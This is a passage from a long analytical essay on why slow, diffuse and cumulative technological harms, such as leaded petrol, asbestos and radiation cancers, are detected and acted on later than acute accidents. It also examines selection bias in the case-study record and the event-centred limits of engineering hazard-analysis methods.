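# Why diffuse, cumulative and societal harms of new technologies are missed more often than acute accidents

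## Acute accidents, slow harms and what it means to miss one

Some harms from new technologies follow at once from an identifiable event, such as a burst boiler or a leak of poisonous gas. Others build up over years of ordinary use, a little in each of very many people, and may be visible only in statistics. Researchers who study risk often claim that people foresee, measure and control sudden harms much better than slow ones. The claim matters to anyone listing a new technology's dangers, and it has come up in arguments over which risks of artificial intelligence deserve most attention. Leaded petrol is a good test case because the same compound did both kinds of damage and the people who argued over it in the 1920s left a detailed record.

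### The refinery and the street

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid lead compound. A few grams in a gallon of petrol suppress knock, the over-rapid burning of fuel that kept engine builders from raising compression to get more power. Researchers at General Motors discovered the effect on 9 December 1921, and drivers could buy the fuel from February 1923. *Ethyl*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive, describes how the workers who made it opened the reactor vessels between batches and squeezed half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots, breathing concentrated vapour as they worked. In 1924 Standard Oil of New Jersey started up such a plant at its Bayway refinery, across the harbour from New York.

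That autumn men at the plant began to hallucinate. They snatched at winged insects that were not there, and several became so violent that others had to put them in straitjackets. The first man died on Saturday 25 October, as Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, recounts. By 30 October five were dead and 35 more had severe neurological symptoms, out of 49 workers, according to Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*

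The response came within days. A horrified county medical examiner called the district attorney, and the story was on front pages by 27 October. A New Zealand newspaper ran a cable about the deaths, dated 31 October, under the heading *Tetraethyl Lead*. By 31 October, New York papers were reporting a ban on sales of the fuel. Philadelphia and New Jersey also banned it, and in early November the New Jersey Labor Commission shut the plant.

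This was less prompt than it looks, because acute harm can also go unnoticed when it comes one case at a time. Men had been dying of the same poison for over a year at two other plants, one run by General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, and one by the chemical company DuPont at Deepwater, New Jersey. The New York Times, in *Tetraethyl Lead Fatal to Makers* (1925), later counted eight deaths and 300 illnesses at Deepwater alone, beginning with Frank Durr, aged 37, in September 1923. A local editor told the paper that he had printed nothing about Durr because DuPont suppressed such news. Nobody outside the companies connected the deaths until five men died in one week near the New York press.

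In October 1922, before the Bayway deaths, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded gasoline would probably hang low over busy roads. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. He assumed that someone would notice if the fuel hurt people.

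Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases, denied that. In a speech on 21 April 1925, quoted in Mielke's *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (2018), he predicted that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly all drivers would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed the danger. On 20 May, the Surgeon General, head of the Public Health Service, brought the companies and their critics together in Washington. *Proceedings of a Conference* (US Public Health Service, 1925) is the transcript. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's professor of industrial medicine, called lead "a slow and cumulative poison" that seldom produces striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even with medical supervision and a conscientious employer, and asked how anyone could do it across a whole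 country.

Henderson also argued that house painters and typesetters already carried about as much lead as their bodies could tolerate, so a little more from the air would make many of them ill. He thought that 999 ordinary physicians in 1,000 would fail to recognise a slight case of poisoning from inhaled lead. He cited the hat makers of Danbury, Connecticut, who worked with mercury. Their hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water, but local doctors could not name the cause.

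The defenders of leaded fuel also had evidence. Inspectors in Cincinnati had visited every filling station and found no employee who knew of any illness from it. A naval officer had flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face, and a doctor found nothing wrong with him afterwards. These were fair tests for quick poisoning but provided almost no evidence about slow poisoning.

The most telling result of the day came from a failed experiment. Robert Kehoe, the companies' medical consultant, had painted leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated. When he analysed the carcasses, he found about the same amount of lead in both groups, because dust from old storage cans in the same room had contaminated all of them. Kehoe reported that the accident had spoiled the comparison. Henderson thought it fairly illustrated what would happen wherever people kept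 leaded petrol.

### From warning to removal

The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to market the fuel, had stopped selling it by the time of the conference. The delegates asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee on the hazards of the fuel's "retail distribution and general use", rightly including the public as well as refinery workers. The committee examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, among them chauffeurs and garage workers who used leaded petrol, others who did not, and men from two factories with heavy lead dust. None had used the fuel for much more than two years, and none was a child. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious clinical poisoning, and in January 1926 the committee saw "no good grounds" for a ban.

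Its members knew how little they had tested. They wrote that widespread use might create quite different conditions, that even the slight storage of lead they had seen might in time lead to chronic disease, and that Congress should pay for further research. Nobody acted on this recommendation. Sales resumed, and for some four decades the Ethyl Corporation's own scientists, chiefly Kehoe, did most of the research, which gave the industry a large say in who bore the burden of proof. Manufacturers did address the acute harm by improving conditions in the plants, but the slow harm led only to a recommendation for further study.

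Better measurement came from people outside the field. Mielke notes that before the 1940s no instrument could detect lead in small enough quantities. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, was using newer instruments to calculate the age of the Earth when he found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory, including his own hair. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. The whole hemisphere now had the same problem as Kehoe's guinea-pig room, with no uncontaminated group left for comparison.

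Evidence of harm at ordinary doses took longer still. Doctors had recognised overt lead poisoning for centuries, but according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduced IQ came only in 1979. That year Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study that measured past exposure by the lead in children's shed teeth. Children with more lead did worse on IQ tests and in the classroom, though none had clinical signs of poisoning.

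By then regulators had already acted. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline on 23 February 1972. Few published studies supported a limit at the time, and the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would back it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*. The agency issued its rules in 1973. A court panel set them aside in 1974, but the full court restored them in 1976, holding that the law did not require proof of actual harm. Carmakers also needed unleaded gasoline from 1975, when they began fitting catalytic converters to cut other exhaust pollutants, because lead ruins the platinum in the converters. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and the limit from 1 January 1986 was 0.1 grams. Leaded gasoline was banned completely for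 road vehicles on 1 January 1996. By that year, young children's average blood lead had fallen to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre, from 16.5 in the mid-1970s.

*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a national survey from 1976 to 1980 that found nearly 80% of young American children had blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre, and 99.8% were above 5. The US threshold for intervention is now 3.5. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol cost Americans alive in 2015 about 824 million IQ points, and that over 170 million of them had had blood lead above the level of clinical concern at the time. The estimate leaves out other countries and all effects except IQ. By comparison, Kovarik puts the number of deaths in the plants at about nineteen.

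### Four properties of a harm

An acute harm is injury or damage that follows quickly from an identifiable event. The Bayway deaths were acute harms because they came within weeks of a new plant starting up.

A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, so no single case stands out. McFarland's total works out to an average loss of about 2.6 IQ points for each of the roughly 320 million Americans of 2015, which no teacher or doctor would notice in any one child. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that an effect researchers call "clinically insignificant" for an individual can be a substantial burden for a population. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study which estimated that a child loses 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre and only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. If the curve has that shape, a given amount of lead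 does more total damage when it is shared among many children than when it is concentrated in a few.

A cumulative harm grows with repeated or continued exposure. Lead, for example, builds up in the skeleton and in city soil.

A societal harm is damage to something people share, such as trust, an institution, a labour market or a common stock of skills. Lead fits this category least well, because each child's loss is a private injury and a generation's loss of skills is mostly the sum of those injuries.

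These properties describe different things about a harm, namely how fast the damage follows, how many people share it, whether it grows with exposure, and what it damages, so a harm can have several of them in almost any combination. The harm to the Danbury hatters was cumulative but not diffuse, because it fell heavily on the workers of one trade in one town. The harm from a single release of a weak carcinogen over a large city would be diffuse but not cumulative. A forged election result could do acute damage to something a whole country shares. Even Bayway was partly cumulative, because the men absorbed the poison over repeated shifts before they broke down. "Slow harm" is a convenient name for any harm that is diffuse, cumulative or societal and has no sudden event that makes it noticeable.

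### Four ways to miss one

"Missed" is also too loose a word. People can fail to imagine a harm. They can imagine it but leave it off the risk list, meaning any written set of harms that an assessment, policy, law or evaluation is meant to cover. They can list it but not measure it, or measure it but not act on it.

In the lead case, Clark had imagined the public harm before the fuel went on sale, and the conference listed it by including general use in the committee's task. The failure came at measurement. A short study of adult men could not have found what Needleman later found in children, and nobody paid for the longer study the committee wanted. This led to inaction, though it did not have to. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, asked the conference to keep the fuel off the market until someone had proved it safe, but most of the health officials wanted proof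 of harm first. The stages also do not always run in order, since the EPA began to act seven years before the convincing IQ evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes lead in petrol among its case studies. It calls most of them "false negatives", cases where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The lead case alone, however, cannot show whether it is typical of other technologies.

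The claim to test is that slow harms fail at more of these stages than acute harms do, or stay stuck at one of them for longer. It would be false if slow and acute harms of similar size passed the four stages about equally often and equally fast. A fair comparison should count only avoidable delay, since some harms take decades to appear and no one in 1925 could have observed forty years of exposure. For the plant workers, about thirteen months passed between Durr's death and the first bans. For the public, it took 57 years to get from Clark's letter to Needleman's study, and 73 to get from the letter to the final ban. Some of this delay was unavoidable because instruments before the 1940s were limited, but a follow-up of the same garage workers would have needed no new instrument.

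Some evidence points the other way. Writing in *Managing Technological Hazards* fifteen years after the first Earth Day of 1970, Robert Kates observed that Americans had become more concerned with the chronic consequences of toxic chemicals than with the acute consequences of technologies such as the car. He also noted that the National Safety Council measured the car's acute toll well, while nobody measured the chronic effects of chemicals well. If he was right, the claim that slow harms are missed more often may be true of some stages, such as measurement, and false of others, such as public concern.

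## What the historical record shows, and what it cannot show

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known attempt to go beyond single cases such as leaded petrol. Its two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013, contain 34 case studies. These are good evidence of how long governments and companies took to act on particular warnings, but because of how the editors chose the cases, they are much weaker evidence that slow harms are missed more often than acute ones.

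### Thirty-four late lessons

For the 2001 volume, the editors chose fourteen well-known hazards, from overfishing to asbestos. They included only hazards whose effects scientists already understood well enough for government responses to be judged. Each author had to say when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what the action or inaction cost, and what lessons followed. The second volume has twenty new cases, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. They include mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and some hazards still in dispute, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. The European Environment Agency chose the new cases with advice from its scientific committee and from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health.

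Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described, as the agency itself told readers. Joe Farman, who wrote about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had run the first study to follow a group of exposed workers over time. These authors knew their cases in detail, but few were neutral about whether someone should have acted sooner.

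The table below dates eight harms from the two volumes. The radiation dates come from Lambert's *Radiation* and the asbestos dates from Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. "General acceptance" is the date by which most specialists, or the responsible government, agreed on the cause. This date is a judgement, and another historian might move it by several years.

| Harm | Acute or slow | First credible warning | General acceptance | First restriction |
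|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: burns, hair loss, eye damage | Acute | 1896 | About 1903 | 1913 (voluntary German rules) |
| Radium and X-rays: cancer | Slow | 1925–29 | 1949 | 1961 (UK regulations) |
| X-rays in pregnancy: leukaemia in the child | Slow | 1958 | 1970s | 1988 (UK rules on patients' doses) |
| Asbestos: scarring of the lungs | Slow | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 (UK dust rules) |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen | Slow | 1959–60 | 1964 | 1980s (tighter UK limits), 1997 (French ban), 1998–99 (UK and EU bans) |
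| CFCs: loss of ozone | Slow | 1974 | 1985–88 | 1977 (US ban in aerosols) |
| DES, a hormone drug for pregnant women: cancer in their daughters | Slow | 1938 or 1971 | 1971 | 1971 (US warning against use in pregnancy) |
| Mercury in fish at Minamata: brain damage | Acute illness after slow build-up | 1956 | 1968 | 1968 (discharge stopped) |

Radiation is the most useful case because one technology caused both acute and cumulative harm in the same profession. Roentgen announced X-rays in 1895, and within a year Thomas Edison and others were reporting injuries to skin and eyes. The physicist Elihu Thomson held his left little finger in the beam over several days, damaged it badly and warned his colleagues. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm and died in 1904. Some doctors still blamed the burns on static electricity or unusually sensitive patients, but those explanations were hard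 to sustain for long.

Cancer took much longer to recognise. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a monthly limit of one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin. Lambert puts this at about 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the present limit for workers. Mutscheller based his limit on the visible burn, and Lambert writes that those who set limits in the 1920s seem not to have realised that cancer might follow years later. By 1934 more than 200 radiologists were reported to have died of cancers probably caused by radiation. It took until 1949 for a meeting of radiation protection specialists in Canada to conclude that any dose might carry some risk.

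Part of that delay was unavoidable because the cancers took years to appear, but the rest was not. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays of pregnant women to leukaemia in their children, but other specialists did not generally accept her result until the 1970s. A later estimate attributed about 5% of childhood cancers to these X-rays, or about 75 cases a year in the United Kingdom. A hospital might have gone years without seeing one, and no doctor could have told it from a cancer with another cause.

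People noticed X-ray burns quickly, but regulation was slow. The first published rules took 17 years and were voluntary, and the United Kingdom had no legal controls until 1961. Shoe shops in the 1940s and 1950s still had X-ray machines that let children look at their own feet.

The slow harms in the table also differ widely. Specialists took only about five years from the first evidence to accept the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, but the 1969 British regulations took no account of cancer. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols three years after the first warning, before anyone had seen the ozone hole. At Minamata, people fell ill in a visible cluster around one bay, but the Japanese government took twelve years to name the factory's mercury as the cause. Official recognition of even a conspicuous harm can take a long time when the people it hurts are poor and the polluter is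 the main local employer.

In the preface to its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency judged that a lack of political will mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. In this report's terms, most of the failures came at the last stage, when people had measured a harm but did not act on it. The cases cannot show how often people fail to imagine a harm, because the editors looked for hazards with an early warning on record.

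### Eighty-eight claimed false alarms

Critics of the agency's approach argue that for every ignored warning, many others deserved to be ignored. The dispute is about the precautionary principle, the rule that governments may act against a serious or irreversible hazard before they have strong proof of harm. For the 2001 volume, the editors looked for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary and asked industry representatives to suggest some. The representatives pointed to an American booklet with about 25 examples but would not pick the strongest half dozen for inclusion.

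*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) describes a search for regulatory false positives, which *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) also reports in the 2013 volume. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or an over-reaction. Most came from four works sceptical of health scares. The researchers counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a regulator had taken mandatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

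Four cases met the criteria. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener suspected of causing cancer. The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation.

Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the other cases to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest were alarms on which no regulator had acted, cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks, and cases where acting against one risk would have created another. Nitrites in bacon, for example, can form carcinogens in the body but also prevent botulism.

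Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, agreed in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that counting false alarms was an excellent idea, but thought that the study's criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. He said the study had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. It had also counted a risk as real when scientists merely knew of no safe threshold. He argued that such criteria would classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might be why the study found so few false alarms. The 2013 chapter still gives the number of false alarms as four.

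Acid rain shows that Cox had a point. Critics had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 federal assessment found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be suffering, but that some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, were. Hansen and Tickner classed the case as a real risk, which is defensible, but a yes-or-no category does not distinguish this limited damage from the widespread damage that people feared in the 1980s, which was mostly absent.

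Slow harms are also difficult to compare with acute ones because false alarms about them are harder to identify. The swine flu alarm began when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix fell ill and one died. Officials feared a repeat of 1918 and committed 135 million dollars, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, so within a year the alarm was clearly false. No comparable event can show that an alarm about cancer from long-term exposure was false. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had found only one substance "probably not carcinogenic", because its standard for ruling out cancer is so strict. False alarms about slow harms therefore tend to stay in the unsettled group and are not counted as false.

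Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones, for example, in the unsettled group because most studies covered less than ten years of use. A 2024 review by Ken Karipidis and colleagues, commissioned by the World Health Organization, has since found with moderate certainty that mobile phone use probably does not cause brain cancer. The worry may well turn out to be a false alarm, a quarter of a century after it began.

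Four is also too low for the purpose here because the definition excludes any alarm on which no regulator acted. The count therefore omits the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was false and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. The exclusion makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but it removes some of the clearest mistakes from a study of how well people foresee harm.

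Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives such as leaded petrol. Their comparison does not measure how often each error occurs, because critics of regulation compiled most of the 88 alleged false positives, people who wanted more precaution compiled the list of false negatives, and neither group drew its cases from a known total of warnings.

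### Checking old forecasts against what happened

A better method is to start from the forecasts. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his students collected predictions about the telephone's effects on society, made between its invention in 1876 and 1940, and compared them with what followed. Many of the predictions were good. The best tended to come from people who understood both the technology and the market, since they had to work out what customers would pay for as well as what the equipment could do.

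Pool also found that the telephone often had opposing effects. It helped companies move their offices away from their factories into city skyscrapers, and it helped people live further from the city. A forecaster could correctly predict either effect without knowing which would be larger. This difficulty is common with societal effects but does not arise with a burst boiler. The telephone is little help in comparing slow harms with acute ones, because it caused hardly any acute harm.

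Pool's book belonged to a 1970s programme called retrospective technology assessment. The US Congress had created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technologies, and the National Science Foundation paid historians to ask what such an assessment would have found if done in the past. The historian Joel Tarr edited a collection of these studies, *Retrospective Technology Assessment* (1977), and studied city sewers himself.

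American cities in the nineteenth century moved a slow harm downstream when they built sewers. They had piped in clean water without planning for where the used water would go, and their cesspools overflowed. Most of the sewers they built in response emptied untreated sewage into rivers, and typhoid rose in towns downstream that drank from those rivers. Many engineers had believed that running water purified itself over a fairly short distance. An honest assessment in 1880 would probably have considered the harm to those towns and dismissed it on the same grounds.

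Retrospective assessment is slow and expensive, few people have done it since, and there is little else to take its place. In 2009, Karl-Erik Sveiby, a management scholar, and colleagues searched the academic literature on innovation for articles about undesirable consequences and found roughly one in a thousand. This shows that people who study innovation have rarely looked for harm of any kind. Toxicologists, accident investigators and epidemiologists do study harms, but they publish in other journals.

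### Slow harms foreseen and acute harms missed

Some slow harms came with clear early warnings. In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, when penicillin had just become available to civilians, Alexander Fleming described how microbes would become resistant to it. He imagined a man who treats his own sore throat with too little penicillin, breeds resistant bacteria and passes them to his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works. By 1948, more than half the staphylococcus infections in one London hospital were resistant.

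Fleming correctly predicted antibiotic resistance but identified only part of its cause. He worried about patients who took too little, but heavy use in hospitals and on farms turned out to matter at least as much. A British government committee warned about antibiotics in animal feed in 1969, and the EU ended their last uses as growth promoters in 2006. People had foreseen resistance before antibiotics were in mass use, listed it as a risk and measured it early, but took decades to act on it.

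Engineers can also miss an acute harm. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in the air over the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights until the metal split. The pressure cycles had weakened it, a process called metal fatigue.

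The two crashes were acute accidents with a cumulative cause, metal fatigue. De Havilland had known about fatigue and had tested for it. Its test cabin survived more than 15,000 simulated flights, while the two aircraft that crashed had made about 1,290 and 900. The engineers had first put the test cabin under much higher pressure to check its strength, and this had stretched the metal at its weakest points, which made it last longer. As with Kehoe's guinea pigs, the result looked reassuring because of how the test was prepared.

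In the Comet's case, unlike the slow ones, the whole fleet was grounded within days of the second crash, and investigators had found the cause by the end of the year. People tend to correct a wrong forecast about an acute harm quickly, though often only after deaths. Nothing comparable forces them to revisit a wrong forecast about a slow harm.

Predictions of societal harm are also very common. The psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) compares worries about social media with earlier worries about radio. In 1941 Mary Preston, an American doctor, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben describes a four-step cycle. People become anxious about a new technology that the young have taken up. Politicians pass the question to scientists. The scientists start from scratch,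 with little theory left over from the last panic. Before they reach an answer, attention moves to a newer technology.

Few people now believe that radio serials damaged a generation, and in that sense the warning was wrong. But Orben's argument does not show that all such warnings are wrong. If researchers always move on before they finish, they will have dropped some correct warnings along with the mistaken ones, and nobody would know which were which. Her account fits badly with the idea that people overlook societal harm, because she describes people who talk about it constantly but fail to measure it.

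### The cells that nobody has counted

To test whether people miss a larger share of slow harms than of acute ones, we would need to know how many harms of each kind they missed and how many they caught.

| | Foreseen in time | Not foreseen in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Acute harm** | Reactor accidents: a US report estimated their likelihood in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island | The Comet's cabin failures |
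| **Slow harm** | Resistance to penicillin; leaded petrol | Ozone loss from CFCs, during some forty years of sale before 1974 |

Nobody appears to have filled in any of the cells from a defined population of technologies. The literature offers only examples, which are easy to find for each cell, as here. The European Environment Agency presents its project as an illustration of how damaging it is to neglect precaution, so it collected slow harms that people had handled badly. The 2001 volume has no case that centres on a crash, an explosion or a collapse, and almost the only one in the 2013 volume is the chapter on the Chernobyl and Fukushima reactor accidents.

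Selecting cases in this way can make it look as if slow harms are missed more often even when they are not. Suppose that new technologies cause 80 slow harms and 20 acute ones, and that people miss exactly half of each. A collection of the missed harms will contain 40 slow ones and 10 acute ones, so four out of five will be slow, although people missed both kinds at the same rate. To know whether slow harms are missed more often, one has to know how many harms of each kind there were.

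Other gaps in the record push in different directions:

- A harm that someone foresaw and prevented leaves little trace. Engineers have stopped a great many bridges from falling down, and no one writes case studies of them. Leaving these out makes people look worse at foresight than they are, probably more so for acute harms, which have long had safety codes.
- A slow harm that nobody has yet detected is in no one's list. This makes the record on slow harms look better than it is, by an amount that is impossible to estimate from the record itself.
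- A false alarm does not belong in the table at all, because no harm occurred. Someone who warned of everything would fill the left-hand column perfectly, so a count of correct warnings means little without a count of incorrect ones.

Hindsight also makes the dates less reliable. In experiments in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been much more likely from the start than the others did, and they gave more weight to the facts that pointed towards it. A historian who knows that asbestos kills will read an old factory report with the same bias.

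Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, gave a good warning about asbestos in 1898, describing the sharp, glass-like particles under the microscope and the injuries to workers' lungs. But she named asbestos as one of four dusty trades that came under observation that year, and inspectors wrote reports every year. To judge whether officials should have acted on her warning, one would want to know how many equally serious warnings those reports contained and how many proved unfounded.

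The DES row has the same difficulty. In 1938 researchers reported tumours in animals given such hormones, and in 1971 doctors found cancers in the daughters of women who had taken DES. The delay is 33 years if counted from the first date and almost none if counted from the second. Many substances cause tumours in animals at some dose, so the 1938 result looks much more like a warning now than it would have then. The European Environment Agency was right to ask that conclusions reflect "the spirit of the times" and avoid the luxury of hindsight, but this is hard to do.

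A sounder study would choose technologies by the year they came into use, regardless of how they turned out. It would record every harm anyone warned of in, say, the first ten years, then check decades later which of those harms had occurred, along with any that nobody had mentioned. Pool did roughly this for one technology. Historians have the archives to do it for fifty, though it would be a large project.

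Until someone does that, the record supports a claim about delay better than a claim about foresight. People have foreseen many slow harms, sometimes very early, and have predicted many others that did not occur. Even after a warning, a slow harm can go unmeasured or unaddressed for decades with no event forcing a decision. Responses to acute harms can also be delayed, as they were with X-ray burns and Minamata. But in the cases that allow a direct comparison, people established the cause of acute damage sooner, and in radiation they also used acute damage as the standard for judging whether a dose was safe. How general this difference is remains unknown, but it perhaps deserves more credence than the case studies alone would justify, because the ways people analyse and measure risk give independent reasons to expect it.

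## Hazard analysis begins with an event

Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have developed formal methods for identifying the dangers of chemical plants, aircraft and reactors. An analyst goes through a design piece by piece and produces a list of risks. These methods work well for accidents, but nearly all of them start from something going wrong, and many slow harms come from products that are working properly.

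### Parts, deviations and trees

The oldest of these methods is failure modes and effects analysis, for which the US military issued a procedure in 1949. The analyst lists the parts of a design and every way each part could fail. A valve, for instance, could stick open, stick shut or leak. The analyst then notes how each failure would affect neighbouring parts and the whole system. Many firms also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

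Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed hazard and operability studies in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's drawings one section of pipework at a time and writes down what each section should do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. With "less flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and which safeguards exist.

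Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts an unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, at the top and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two independent failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either failure alone would cause the event and both are unlikely, adding their probabilities gives a good approximation.

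An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, the failure or act that starts an accident, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vessel of tetraethyl lead leaks once in ten years, the alarm fails one time in ten and the ventilation fails one time in twenty. Leaks with neither alarm nor ventilation would then happen 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 times a year, or about once in 2,000 years. The analyst can repeat the calculation with a better alarm to see how much it helps.

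People who use any of these methods ask what could fail, or how a system could depart from its design. This is reasonable for a missile or a cooling pipe, where the design is safe as long as everyone follows it.

### The list as a set of triplets

The standard definition of what such a list contains comes from two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible answer is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

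R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick treated risk as a table with one row for each scenario. They rejected the common shorthand of probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Instead, they arranged the rows from least to most damage and added up the probabilities from the bottom. The resulting curve shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage.

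Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, explained where the rows come from. The analyst should first write a clear description of S₀, the "as-planned" scenario. Any risk scenario must depart from S₀ at some point, and the initiating event happens at that point. A tree of scenarios grows from each initiating event, depending on what happens next. An event tree traces these scenarios forward from the initiating event, and a fault tree traces them back from an unwanted end.

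Kaplan admitted that finding scenarios was largely an art. To help find them, he recommended a Russian technique in which the analyst asks how to make something go wrong on purpose, rather than what can go wrong. This is a good way to find hidden weaknesses, but the analyst is still looking for a departure from the plan.

### Harm that follows the plan

Suppose a team had carried out a hazard and operability study of a filling station in 1925. "More flow" would have led it to an overfilled tank and a fire, and "reverse flow" might have led it to petrol seeping into the ground. But lead came out of the exhaust even when the pump delivered the right amount of leaded petrol and the engine burned it as designed. Nothing had departed from the plan, so the team would have had no initiating event to enter in the table. Even at Bayway, shovelling out the vessels between batches was part of the job,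 so a team that took the job description as its plan could have overlooked it.

The alternative is to start from exposure. The analyst estimates how many people are exposed at each moment, multiplies by the rate at which exposure harms them, and adds up the results over time:

H = Σ N(t) × r(t) × Δt

Here N(t) is the number of people exposed during period t, Δt is the length of the period, and r(t) is the harm rate, the number of cases per exposed person per unit of time above the background rate. The background rate is how often the same harm occurs without the technology. As the periods get shorter, the sum approaches the integral of N(t) × r(t) over time, and neither expression has a term for an event.

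Epidemiologists and chemical regulators already know this. Kaplan told the Society for Risk Analysis that many of its members used "risk" to mean a dose-response curve, which gives the share of people or animals that fall ill at each dose. Methods for analysing slow harm therefore existed alongside the methods for accidents. The people who draw up the list can still miss a harm if they know only the engineers' methods, or if they consult toxicologists about chemicals but nobody about other kinds of harm.

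Suppose that 500 million people use a product that, in normal use, seriously injures 1 in 100,000 of them each year. That makes 5,000 serious injuries a year, or about 14 a day, in different places and with no visible connection. If a safety team considers only single events with more than 50 victims, it will exclude all of these injuries, because each is a separate event with one victim. It would still consider a faulty batch that injured 60 people at once every ten years, although that averages only six injuries a year. Some recent AI laws have thresholds of this kind.

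The total also depends on how exposure changes. If the product has 100 million users in its first year and gains another 100 million each year, it will accumulate 1.5 billion user-years by the end of the fifth year. At a constant rate of 1 injury per 100,000 user-years, that means 15,000 injuries. If the harm is cumulative, the rate itself rises with each person's past use. If all 500 million people start together, and the rate is 1 in 100,000 in the first year and rises by the same amount each year, the product injures 5,000 people in the first year, 25,000 in the fifth, and 75,000 over the five years. Makers who relied on a careful one-year trial and assumed the rate would stay constant would have expected 25,000. The committee that examined garage workers in 1925 also had evidence from only a short period of exposure.

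Kaplan and Garrick reproduced a real chart with the same omission from the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US report on reactor accidents. The chart compares how often air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters kill at least a given number of people, and its horizontal scale starts at ten deaths. The study left out car crashes for lack of data, but noted that they killed about 50,000 people a year. Including them would have had little effect on the curves, because few car crashes kill ten people. That was acceptable in a chart meant for comparing disasters, but a reader who used it to learn how machines kill Americans would have missed the most common way.

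### Can a triplet hold a slow harm?

Defenders of the triplet can reply that a scenario may be anything, including something slow. Kaplan himself argued this with the example of laboratory animals. If S₀ is that the animal stays healthy, then "it gets sick" is a scenario, and its likelihood at a given dose is the share of animals that fall ill. The table can therefore include the whole dose-response curve.

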